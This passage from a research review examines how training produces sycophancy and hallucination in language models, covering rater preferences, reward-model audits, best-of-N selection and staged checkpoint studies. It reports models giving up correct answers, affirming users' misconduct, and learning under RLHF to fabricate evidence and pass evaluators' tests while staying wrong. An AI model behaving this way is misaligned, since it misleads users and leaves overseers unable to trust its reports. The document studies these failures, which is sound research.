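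However, p is the rate of agreement when the prompt contains the user's view. A model may answer a neutral question correctly and still have a high p once a user has contradicted it. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested how far certainty protects a correct answer. They used 13 checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training) from five families of open models with seven or eight billion parameters. They measured how strongly each checkpoint favoured its own answers to multiple-choice questions before any user expressed a view, then added "I think the answer is X", where X was wrong.

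When this sentence came before the question, the checkpoints trained beyond the base-model stage switched to X on 12 to 52 per cent of the questions they had got right. On the fifth of those questions where they were most confident, they switched only a few per cent of the time. The sentence reduced the model's preference for its own answer by a broadly similar amount on every question, and where the model was most confident, the preference was usually large enough that it kept its answer. But when the user said the same thing after the model had answered, these checkpoints switched on 61 to 100 per cent of questions, and for most of them confidence made little difference. OLMo 2 switched on all of the questions it was most confident about. Qwen2.5 Instruct was the exception, and switched on only about a quarter of its most confident answers.

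So knowledge keeps p low only in some conversations, at least for models of this size that answer with a single letter. Post-training, the training that follows pretraining, can also change p while the model's knowledge stays much the same. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compares Meta's Llama-3.1-70B with Llama-3.3-70B, which has the same pretrained weights but updated post-training, and reports that the newer model was sycophantic about a tenth as often.

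Yao and colleagues also looked for the stage at which models start to give in. When the user objected without naming another answer, base models mostly kept theirs, while every later checkpoint dropped its answer more often than its base model did. The change was already present after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. They conclude that this behaviour can't be an amplification of something base models do. This is compatible with the theorem, whose base policy is usually the fine-tuned model, but it means a high p may come from the example dialogues rather than from raters. Preference training then made giving in less common in Tülu 3 and more common in OLMo 2. The theorem allows for both. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, notes that Shapira and colleagues show that the direction depends on bias in the comparison data, which is a weaker claim than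 that RLHF always increases sycophancy.

### When rater bias creates a reward gap

Training amplifies a reward gap but doesn't create one, so the gap has to come from raters' comparisons. Only mixed pairs, in which one response agrees with the user and the other corrects them, can favour one kind of response over the other. The mixed-pair statistic, B, is the average over all mixed pairs of the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the agreeing response. A pair contributes zero if raters split evenly, 1 if 73 per cent prefer the agreeing response, and −1 if 73 per cent prefer the correction.

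B equals the reward gap if some set of rewards reproduces all the raters' preferences exactly and the developer has unlimited comparisons. Under these conditions, the fitted reward model matches the raters' odds on every pair, so the logarithm of the odds for each pair is the difference between its two rewards. Averaging these differences gives the gap.

Human preferences seldom fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Under that model, if raters prefer X to Y by two to one and Y to Z by three to one, they must prefer X to Z by six to one. Shapira and colleagues construct a set of four responses that breaks this rule, for which B is 0.32 but the fitted reward gap is −0.07. They also prove that the gap is still positive if B is large enough. For example, if every mixed-pair preference lies between 10 and 90 per cent, in both the data and the fitted model, and the fitted model's predictions are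 off by two percentage points on average, the guarantee requires B to exceed about 0.22. Raters who chose agreement 56 per cent of the time on every mixed pair would be just over that threshold.

Training can reduce agreement even when raters prefer it in most comparisons. Suppose 90 per cent of agreeing responses are mildly flattering and beat a correction 65 per cent of the time, while the other 10 per cent are grotesque and win once in a thousand comparisons. Agreement then wins about 59 per cent of all mixed comparisons. Each mild response contributes 0.62 to the average and each grotesque one contributes −6.9, so B is about −0.13. The reward gap is therefore negative, and very weak optimisation will reduce agreement.

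This exception probably matters less in practice than it sounds. It requires raters to be almost unanimous, and careless clicks alone could prevent that. If the grotesque responses won 5 per cent of the time, B would be positive again. The exception also disappears under stronger pressure. With the original figures, agreement increases at any pressure above about 0.06, and at a pressure of 1 it rises from 30 to about 42 per cent. Training soon stops the model from producing the grotesque responses and shifts it towards the mild ones, so how badly the grotesque ones score hardly matters.

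Rare responses with very high rewards matter more as the pressure rises, because e^(βr) grows so fast. In another counterexample from Shapira and colleagues, every agreeing response earns 1, while corrections usually earn 0 but occasionally earn a large reward. If one correction in a hundred earns 4, the average reward strongly favours agreement, at 1 compared with 0.04 for corrections. At a pressure of 1, agreement rises from 30 to 43 per cent. At a pressure of 2, it falls from 30 to 9 per cent, because the rare high-reward correction dominates the average of e^(βr).

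If the two groups are swapped, corrections always earn 1 and one flattering response in a hundred earns 4. Light training then reduces flattery from 30 to 19 per cent, but doubling the training pressure raises it to 64 per cent. This should worry developers, because anyone who had checked only the average rewards, or only the results of light training, would have expected flattery to fall. Average gaps are still worth measuring. Using public reward models, Shapira and colleagues found positive gaps on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of their prompts.

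### Why raters might favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why B might be positive. Raters may choose the response that seems kinder or saves the user's face, even when they don't share the user's belief. They may also choose the response that matches their own belief, which favours the user's misconception whenever they share it. In either case, B can be positive both for users who think a policy works and for users who think it fails, and the reward model then learns to favour agreement in general rather than one side of the issue.

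If raters favour their own beliefs, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person always holds the view expressed in the prompt. Shapira and colleagues call this author-coupled labelling and conjecture that it produces more sycophantic rewards and models than labelling by independent raters.

Suppose people who hold a misconception prefer a response that agrees with it to one that corrects it 80 per cent of the time, and everyone else does so 40 per cent of the time. If the raters wrote the prompts and hold the misconception, agreement wins 80 per cent of comparisons and earns about 1.4 more units of reward than correction. If the raters are independent and one in five holds the misconception, agreement wins 48 per cent and earns slightly less than correction. Independent raters would help less with popular misconceptions, which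 many of them share, and wouldn't reduce a preference for kindness. The paper doesn't test the conjecture, but one could by having prompt authors and strangers rate the same pairs of responses. The result would matter commercially, because a thumbs-up button always collects ratings from the person who wrote the prompt.

Shapira and colleagues also think their analysis supports replacing human raters with written rules or other models, which might not inherit human biases. But a later paper, *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), fits a reward to preferences from Gemma, an open Google model, when it was following Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The fitted reward still had a positive weight on sycophancy, even though the constitution explicitly discourages it.

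### What the proofs leave out

The proofs assume unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can represent any set of rewards, and training that reaches the exact optimum, none of which developers have. Exact optimisation may be the least realistic assumption, because the formula adjusts the responses to each prompt separately, while a real network uses the same weights for all prompts. A habit of agreeing that earns a higher reward on some prompts can spread to others where correcting the user would score higher. Conversely, a developer may stop training long before the optimum, and the model will then change less than the formula predicts.

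*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more pessimistic result by modelling a learner that can't represent honesty and agreement as separate qualities. The learner assumes that if people approve of agreement some share of the time, they must approve of honesty the rest of the time. Suppose people actually approve of 60 per cent of agreeing answers and 70 per cent of honest ones. A learner that always agrees gets 60 per cent approval, infers that honesty would get 40 per cent, and keeps agreeing. A learner that is always honest stays honest. In this model, honesty is the only stable outcome if people approve of it more than half the time and of agreement less than half the time.

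If that described real training, rewarding correction more than flattery might not be enough to remove sycophancy. But the result depends on a learner that infers the value of one behaviour from approval of the other. In standard RLHF, the model can sample both kinds of response and receive a separate score for each, so it should learn that honesty is rewarded more. Persistent sycophancy is more plausible in a model that hardly ever tries honesty.

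The binary notion of agreement is a more serious limitation, because much of what people call sycophancy involves no false claim. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers also count emotional validation, uncritical moral endorsement and undeserved praise as sycophancy. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that tests based on explicit beliefs and a ground truth miss such behaviour, and they define social sycophancy as excessive protection of a user's desired self-image. Theorem 1 still applies, since g can be a graded score for flattery, but someone has to decide how much praise a poem deserves before calling the praise excessive.

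Knowledge is also less likely to protect a model here. A model can be almost certain that the Great Wall isn't visible from the Moon, which keeps p close to zero, but no comparable fact settles whether a user was right to stop speaking to their sister. If the base policy takes the user's side half the time, one unit of reward at a pressure of 1 raises that to 73 per cent.

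## What raters, users and benchmarks reward in practice

The proofs assume a preference for agreement and derive its effect on trained models. Researchers can check whether this preference exists and how strong it is without training a model, because developers have published some of the comparisons and reward models they use.

### What raters choose

Anthropic's 2023 study of sycophancy examined 15,000 pairs of responses, drawn at random from comparisons the company had collected to make its models more helpful. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. A logistic regression estimated how much each feature raised a response's chance of being preferred, all else being equal. The regression predicted the raters' choice in 71.3 per cent of the pairs held back for testing. A 52-billion-parameter reward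 model trained on the same data was right in about 72 per cent, so the 23 features probably capture most of what a reward model could learn from these comparisons.

Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the most predictive features of which response raters preferred, though not always the top one. Raters also rewarded truthfulness. No single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, so if two responses were otherwise equal, the one that agreed with the user would win at most about 56 per cent of the time. Strong optimisation can still turn a bias of this size into a large change in behaviour.

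But the regression doesn't record whether the user was right. If most users in the data held correct views, a preference for matching them would be mostly a preference for good answers. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) tried to separate the two preferences in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They used three sets of human comparisons: the Anthropic data; Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two models' answers; and Community Alignment, for which annotators in five countries compared four responses at a time. A language model gave each claim a user made a label such as valid, invalid or contested, and placed each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. In two checks, the model's judgment of whether a response agreed inappropriately matched human labels about 92 per cent of the time.

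| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpfulness and harmlessness data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won about 59 per cent of the time in the first two datasets and 52 per cent in the third. The first two figures are a little higher than Anthropic's estimate, but they are raw win rates. The more agreeable response may also have been clearer or more complete, and the regression was designed to control for such differences.

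Much of the gap comes from cases where the user was right. When the user made a valid factual claim, the gap was about 14 points in both the Anthropic data and Chatbot Arena. On invalid claims about morality or personal relationships, it was only 3.4 points in the Anthropic data but 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena. Community Alignment raters slightly preferred the less agreeable response to such claims, by 2.3 points. They preferred it by 7.7 points when users made unsupported claims about themselves.

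Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because people generally like agreement. That seems right, but it shouldn't reassure developers much. The researchers themselves raise the possibility that a reward model trained mostly on users who are right may learn to favour agreement even when users are wrong. The preference for validation was also stronger when users signalled that they did not want to be contradicted. In Chatbot Arena, the gap rose from 7.8 points on low-stakes claims to 16.3 on high-stakes ones, although in the Anthropic data it fell from 12.5 to 2.9.

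The larger gap on invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena is consistent with the conjecture that people reward agreement more when they rate answers to their own prompts. Chatbot Arena voters are ordinary users judging replies to questions they asked, while Anthropic's crowdworkers were playing the part of a user. But the datasets also differ in instructions, topics and the models that wrote the responses, and the overall gap is slightly larger in the Anthropic data.

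*ELEPHANT*, an earlier study, examined social sycophancy, which is flattery in a broader sense. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report that the study found slightly higher rates of it in preferred responses than in rejected ones across four datasets.

### Flattery against a good correction

A small average preference could hide a strong one on particular questions, so some audits compare a flattering answer directly with a correction. Anthropic collected 266 common misconceptions and sorted them into eight difficulty levels by the probability Claude 2 gave each of being true. For each misconception, it prepared a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a convincing argument for the user's mistaken view.

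The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the flattering reply higher than the bare correction for 95 per cent of the misconceptions. This is weak evidence that it rewarded agreement itself, because the flattering reply was also fuller and more persuasive. The correction with an explanation is a fairer comparison, and the reward model usually scored it higher than the flattering reply. On the hardest misconceptions, though, the flattering reply still scored higher 45 per cent of the time.

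Even that comparison favours flattery somewhat. The researchers generated 4,096 flattering replies to each misconception and kept the one that a related reward model scored highest, but they didn't select the corrections this way. The result is therefore better evidence of how well highly optimised flattery could score than of how the reward model scores everyday answers. The test still matters because strong optimisation tends to find such replies.

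Anthropic then showed each pair of replies, one flattering and one correcting the misconception with an explanation, to five crowdworkers. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. These workers had not written the prompts and didn't necessarily share the misconceptions, and the researchers didn't let them look anything up. When they chose the flattering reply, the most likely reason is that it persuaded them. Replacing users with independent raters would not remove this source of error, and adding more raters would help only where most of them already know the answer. Expert raters, or raters with time to check, might do better.

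### Public reward models

Shapira and colleagues measured the reward gap using public reward models and questions from sets such as TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and TriviaQA, which tests general knowledge. In one version of the prompts, the user suggested a wrong answer but said they weren't sure. In the other, the user wrongly objected to the model's first answer and asked "Are you sure?" For each prompt, the researchers instructed a model to write 64 responses that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then compared the average scores of the two groups.

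The reward models scored the agreeing response higher on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts and the correction higher on the rest. The share favouring agreement was slightly larger when the user objected than when they made a suggestion, and it was similar across question sets and types of reward model. Flattery therefore met the test for a rewarded failure on a large minority of prompts.

A developer would also want to know how large the gaps are, since the share of positive ones doesn't show whether the average over all prompts is positive. Suppose agreement leads by two units on 35 per cent of prompts and trails by one unit on the other 65 per cent. The average gap is then 0.05 in favour of agreement, even though correction scores higher on nearly twice as many prompts. The 128 responses also may not resemble what a model would write unprompted. A model told to defend a false answer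 may do so less gracefully than one that drifts into agreement, in which case the measured gaps would understate the problem. They would overstate it if the instruction produced unusually polished flattery.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five public reward models. It took questions on which a reward model preferred the right answer, added a sentence in which the user suggested a wrong one, and counted how often the model switched to the user's answer. The agreeing and disagreeing replies follow a one-sentence template and differ only in the answer they name, so neither is better written.

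| Reward model | School mathematics | MMLU (exam questions) | PlausibleQA | BigBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 86.9% | 55.3% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 75.6% | 50.0% | 26.5% | 55.4% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 59.6% | 34.6% | 33.6% | 54.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.0% | 23.9% | 11.7% | 30.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 25.2% | 21.9% | 19.5% | 36.5% |

The rates run from about 12 to 87 per cent, so how often a reward model favours agreement depends heavily on the model and the subject of the question. The two Skywork-Qwen models come from the same developer and model family, but the larger one switched less on all four sets of questions. If both learned from similar comparisons, the difference can't come from the raters. A reward model that can't identify the right answer has little to go on except the user's suggestion, much as a chatbot gives way more easily when its confidence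 in an answer is low. In that case, a better reward model could shrink the gap without any change in the human data.

The researchers also looked for a direction in each reward model's internal activations that separates agreement from disagreement, and removed it. This more than halved the switching rate of Skywork-Qwen-8B on BigBench, to 16 per cent, but raised that of AllenAI-Llama-8B on mathematics from 76 to 89 per cent. These uneven results suggest that agreement isn't a single quantity that one can subtract from a reward.

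When a language model grades replies against written criteria, the criteria can reward agreement even if no rater does. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus, without mentioning sycophancy, to write grading rubrics for desirable qualities. The rubric for supportiveness rewarded replies that validated the user's views and marked down those that challenged them. The one for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". These examples aren't typical, because the researchers picked 20 values likely to have this effect from a list of 3,602. But they show how a developer trying to encourage kindness could end up rewarding flattery. Anyone who reads the rubric can see this bias, unlike one spread over thousands of human choices.

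### What users like

Raters compare answers for pay or out of curiosity, whereas a user may have a personal stake in what the chatbot tells them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments on the effect of affirming answers, with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of the experiments, with about 800 participants each, people imagined being in one of four personal disputes. The disputes came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and in each case the forum had judged that the writer did. Participants then read a reply that either affirmed the writer's behaviour or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot was set up either to affirm them or to do the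 opposite, and the affirming version endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

Participants who received affirming answers rated themselves as more in the right in the dispute, by about 62 and 43 per cent in the two imagined scenarios and 25 per cent in the live chat. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28, 21 and 10 per cent respectively.

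People nevertheless liked these answers more. In an earlier preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported ratings from the live chat and from one experiment in which participants imagined the situation. In both, participants rated the affirming answers 9 per cent higher in quality and said they were 13 per cent more likely to use the model again for similar questions. They also trusted the model's competence and morals 6 to 9 per cent more. Participants called the affirming chatbot "objective" and "fair" about as often as they did the critical one, so many probably didn't notice that it was flattering them.

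In the live chat, users rated the affirming chatbot's quality 0.46 points higher than the critical one's on a seven-point scale. The published confidence interval implies that the ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If they followed a bell curve, a user of the affirming chatbot would give a higher rating than a user of the critical one roughly 59 per cent of the time. This rough conversion puts users' liking for affirmation in the same range as the raters' preferences in the Anthropic and Chatbot Arena data.

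In the live experiment, however, the researchers instructed the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. A candid adviser would sometimes have told participants that they were right, and might have been tactful when they were wrong, so some of the difference in ratings may reflect a dislike of harsh or unfair criticism rather than of candour. The imagined scenarios are a better test in this respect because the forum had judged the behaviour to be wrong, and the affirming answers still got higher ratings. But each participant saw only one kind of answer, so nobody chose between them, and what people say about using a model again may not match what they do.

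Some evidence suggests that people do not always prefer sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues cite four studies, including Carro (2024) and Sun and Wang (2025), for the claim that systems which rarely challenge mistaken premises feel less trustworthy. Some Community Alignment raters also marked down unwarranted validation. These findings may not contradict the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. Someone who asks a factual question may discover that the chatbot was wrong to agree, while someone told they were right to cut off a friend is unlikely to get such a clear refutation. Cheng and colleagues also suggest that people might stop preferring flattery once they recognize it, just as they lose trust in an insincere friend.

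The timing of a rating could matter as much as who gives it. A score given straight after the answer records how the answer felt before the user has acted on it, for example by apologising or refusing to, and seen what happened. Both the thumbs-up button and the experiments by Cheng and colleagues collect immediate judgments, so neither shows what the same people would say a month later.

### What benchmarks pay for

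Benchmarks are easier to audit than people because their scoring rules are public. In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular evaluations, drawn from two general leaderboards plus SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Nine of the ten gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades answers to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Even under its rubric, an answer that admits ignorance could score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations, because admitting ignorance doesn't help the user. Kalai and colleagues repeated this criticism in the *Nature* version.

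Several of the ten benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, which reward guessing far more than open questions do. A blind guess among the four options in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, earns a quarter of a point on average, while a guess at someone's birthday earns 1/365 of a point. GPQA would have to deduct a third of a point for each wrong answer to make blind guessing worth nothing on average. MMLU-Pro, which has ten options, would have to deduct a ninth. Even with these penalties, a model that could rule out some of the options would gain by guessing among the rest.

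Humanity's Last Exam publishes a calibration error alongside accuracy, but Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could get a perfect calibration score by answering every question wrongly and giving each answer zero confidence. Publishing the calibration error also does little to discourage guessing if developers and customers look mainly at accuracy.

The benchmark audit is more conclusive than the rater audits because none of the nine scoring rules it examined favours abstaining. But it can't show how much those rules have shaped any particular model.

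### Whether the model learned it from that signal

Similarly, evidence that raters favour flattery doesn't show that their ratings caused a model to flatter people, because the model may have done so before it received any ratings. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility with three families of open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had released checkpoints from each stage of training. Its three tests measured whether a model abandoned correct answers under pressure, echoed the user's opinions, and protected the user's self-image.

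Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training. In all nine combinations of model and test, the checkpoint fine-tuned only on examples scored at least 92 per cent as high as the checkpoint after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in one. On the test of protecting the user's self-image, for example, Tülu 3 scored 47.5 per cent as a base model, 74.5 per cent after fine-tuning and 73.7 per cent after preference training. This fits the finding by Yao and colleagues that models begin to give in to objections during fine-tuning.

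Yang and colleagues then audited the training data. They found a direction in each model's activations associated with agreeing, and measured how strongly each dataset activated it. In two of the three model families, the fine-tuning and preference datasets activated it about equally on average. But there was much more fine-tuning data, and in every family the four datasets that activated the direction most strongly were all fine-tuning sets. Yang and colleagues call this suggestive evidence, because a dataset can activate the direction without having taught the model to agree.

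These results are evidence against blaming human raters for most of the sycophancy in these models. Training could still be rewarding sycophancy rather than just failing to prevent it, because fine-tuning rewards the model for reproducing example answers. If those answers flatter the user, the model is rewarded for flattery before anyone compares two responses, and whoever chose the examples is responsible. Correcting only the preference data would then leave the main source of sycophancy in place.

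The results may not carry over to the largest commercial chatbots. The three models have between three and eight billion parameters, and their developers trained them directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. A company that optimises harder, or that feeds its users' ratings into training, could get a much larger effect from the same small bias. Preference training can also still be partly at fault when a model was already flattering users before it began. Anthropic observed that a reward model that strongly penalised sycophancy should have trained it out of Claude 2, which did not happen.

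## Training experiments that strengthen the signal

If a training signal causes a failure, optimising harder against that signal should make the failure more common. Researchers can test this by measuring the failure before, during and after reinforcement learning. Best-of-N selection is a test that takes less compute. It samples N responses from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest reward. A larger N means stronger optimisation pressure.

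Shapira and colleagues prove a formula for best-of-N that resembles their formula for training. Let U be the share of the model's responses that score no higher than a given response. Then, for any score g of a behaviour:

change in the average of g = N × covariance of g and U^(N−1)

Best-of-N depends only on how the reward model ranks responses, whereas training also depends on the size of the reward differences. Suppose a model agrees with a false view 30 per cent of the time, and the reward model ranks every agreeing response above every correction. Best-of-N then returns a correction only if all N responses are corrections. Agreement rises to 51 per cent with two responses, 76 per cent with four and 94 per cent with eight. If the reward model instead ranks every correction above every agreeing response, agreement falls to 9 per cent with two responses and below 1 per cent with four.

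### Optimising against Claude 2's reward model

In 2023, Anthropic ran both kinds of test using the reward model from Claude 2's training, and tracked three forms of sycophancy. Feedback sycophancy is how much warmer the model's comments on an argument are when the user claims to like it rather than dislike it. Answer sycophancy is how much the user's suggested answer changes the model's accuracy. When the user credits a famous poem to the wrong poet, mimicry sycophancy is how often the model repeats the mistake without correcting it.

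The best-of-N experiment used 32 responses to each prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful. Answer and mimicry sycophancy fell as N increased, but feedback and mimicry sycophancy rose during Claude 2's reinforcement learning.

Mimicry therefore fell with best-of-N but rose with reinforcement learning. The two tests started from different models, which may explain part of the difference. But best-of-N also chooses among responses to the test prompts themselves, so the fall suggests that the reward model tended to rank responses without the mistake higher. In reinforcement learning, a tendency to go along with users could earn reward on other prompts and spread to the poems. If that happened, training increased mimicry even though mimicry did not earn higher reward on the test prompts.

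The researchers also made a less sycophantic reward model by starting each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers. Responses selected with this version were consistently less sycophantic than those selected with the original. So the original could separate more truthful responses from less truthful ones to some extent, but its ordinary scores gave that difference too little weight.

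For a harder test, they instructed a model to flatter the user and sampled 4,096 responses to each of their 266 misconceptions. Using Claude 2's reward model to select among them made the responses more truthful on average, but on the hardest misconceptions the selected response was still flattering about 75 per cent of the time. An ideal selector that always picks a truthful response when there is one still ended up with a flattering response about 25 per cent of the time, presumably because none of the 4,096 responses corrected the user. So in about half of the hardest cases, a truthful response was available but the reward model scored a flattering one higher.

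Some forms of sycophancy may rise while others fall because they are separate behaviours. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, compared three proposed modes of sycophancy across 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier that read only the model's responses identified the mode 57.8 per cent of the time, but a linear rule applied to the model's internal activations separated the modes perfectly from the fourteenth layer onwards. Perfect separation is less impressive than it sounds, since activations have thousands of dimensions and the modes respond most strongly to different inputs. Still, the result gives little reason to expect one reward to raise or lower all forms of sycophancy together.

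### Sorting prompts by their reward gap

The reward gap should predict whether optimisation increases or decreases sycophancy on a given prompt. Shapira and colleagues tested this by separating prompts with a positive average gap, where agreement scores higher, from those with a negative one. They then applied best-of-N to a model fine-tuned on examples. As N grew, the selected responses agreed with the user's mistake more often on the positive-gap prompts and less often on the negative-gap prompts.

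The researchers measured the gaps on staged responses from a different model, because measuring them on the same responses used for selection would have made the result almost circular. The experiment shows that such gaps predict the effect of selection on more natural responses. A developer could measure these gaps to find risky prompts before training.

Shapira and colleagues also found that, across all the prompts, a version of the model trained with reinforcement learning agreed with users' mistakes more often than the version fine-tuned only on examples. This is a little surprising, because correcting the user had the higher average reward on most prompts. The reward gaps may have been larger on the prompts where agreeing had the higher average, or a few flattering responses may have scored extremely well. The model could also have learned to agree on those prompts and then done the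 same on the others, as may have happened with Claude 2.

### Wrong answers that win approval

A model can also win approval for a wrong answer without agreeing with anyone. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two seven-billion-parameter models. The first chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Its reward came from either a reward model trained on human judgments of such arguments or a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. The second wrote Python programs and earned a point if a program passed the two simplest tests, which resembled the checks the study's evaluators tended to write.

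Wen and colleagues then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge the outputs, allowing three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program. The last two columns of the table cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
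|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The trained reading model fabricated more convincing evidence, such as statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote less readable code that often passed the evaluators' own tests despite being wrong. None of this is sycophancy, because the prompts contained no view for the model to agree with. The fabricated evidence is hallucination, and the reward for it came from approval rather than accuracy scoring.

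Later work casts doubt on how much of this would happen in ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that the original code cut each passage off after a few hundred words. GPT-4o rated 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened passages as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the passage, so they could score an argument only on how plausible it sounded. When Chandna and colleagues reran the code, the trained models answered with the same letter about 98 per cent of the time.

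They then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer Llama model that reasoned before answering, and gave both the model and its reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas it had stayed at around 50 in the original set-up. When they kept the newer model but withheld the full passage again, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the original decline also depended on the older model or on its answering without reasoning.

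Wen defended the missing passage by saying that human judges in earlier research had not seen the whole text either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other aids for checking an argument. They accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in products trained on users' feedback. They did not repeat the human evaluation, and they tested only one of the three settings. In the programming task, they found that the code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

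Together, the two papers support a narrower conclusion than the original title's. Training can reward persuasion when the scorer cannot check an answer, but giving the scorer the source text can make answering correctly the easier way to earn reward. Even this is not certain, because the repair gave the source text to both the model and its scorer, so some of the improvement must have come from the model being able to read it.

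### Did sycophancy begin in pretraining?

Optimisation can increase sycophancy without having created it. Yao and colleagues describe a dispute over its origin. In 2022, Perez and colleagues reported that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that RLHF neither added to this agreement nor removed it. In 2023, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist reran one of their tests, on opinions about language research, using OpenAI's models. The base models showed little or no sycophancy, and only the later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with the user. That same year, however, Wei and colleagues found sycophancy in Google's larger PaLM base models, and found that instruction tuning increased it.

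Yao and colleagues think much of the later disagreement comes from failing to distinguish between giving weight to a claim placed before the question and giving in to objections. In their tests, every base model already gave weight to such claims. A claim from a professor moved the base models more than one from a stranger who was usually wrong, and post-training mostly preserved such rankings. In 196 of 200 comparisons between a base model and its released descendant, the same source or wording had the stronger effect in both. Giving in to objections began mostly with fine-tuning.

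This distinction explains why a study of stated opinions and a study of objections might reach different conclusions. It doesn't settle the original dispute, because Perez and colleagues and nostalgebraist both tested stated opinions. Their models came from different companies, so both results could be right.

Studies of how models respond to objections may also get different results. Yao and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Genadi and colleagues in which base models with three to four billion parameters gave up their answers about half the time under a bare challenge. In the same year, Gupta and colleagues concluded that base models "barely cave".

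The date of the training data also complicates these experiments. Since late 2022, people have posted many chatbot conversations online, and later base models have trained on some of them. If early chatbots learned flattery from human ratings, a newer base model may imitate it whenever a prompt looks like a chat. Reinforcement learning might then add little, because the model would already flatter users about as much as the reward favours. In that case, strengthening the signal would not increase flattery, even though the same kind of signal originally caused it.

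Chatbot text in the pretraining data can't fully explain sycophancy, because the models Perez and colleagues tested in 2022 and the original PaLM were trained before ChatGPT was released. It could still explain part of the sycophancy in recent open models, including those in which Yang and colleagues found that most of it was already present before preference training. Researchers could test this by pretraining two otherwise identical models, one with chatbot conversations removed from its data.

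Each origin affects the persistence claim differently. If sycophancy comes from pretraining and the later reward is neutral, a patch has a good chance of lasting because no reward pushes the model back. If sycophancy comes from the later reward, each new round of optimisation can undo a patch, and removing the bias from the reward should remove much of the problem. If it comes from old chatbot text, even the persistence claim is too optimistic. A developer could correct its reward completely and still start its next model from a base that flatters users, so it would have to penalise flattery rather than just stop rewarding it.

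### Training on correctness alone

The proofs about hallucination do not settle whether a habit of guessing spreads from questions a model sometimes gets right to ones it has no chance of getting right. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) provides some evidence that it does.

Shi and colleagues trained four open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. A right answer earned one point, and a wrong answer or a refusal earned nothing. They then tested the models on three sets of unanswerable questions. Two contained mathematics problems with missing or contradictory information, and the third contained questions such as "where are all aliens located?"

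After training, every model refused fewer unanswerable problems on every test set. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, went from refusing 30 per cent of them in one mathematics set to refusing 8 per cent. In nine of the twelve combinations of model and test set, the final refusal rate was 2 per cent or less. One problem gave the average of some consecutive numbers after someone had erased one of them, but omitted the starting number. A trained model assumed there were 18 numbers and confidently gave an answer.

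The prompts included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. This is the simplest kind of patch, and it had little effect. Training on correctness then removed most of that effect, as the persistence claim predicts when optimisation continues after a patch.

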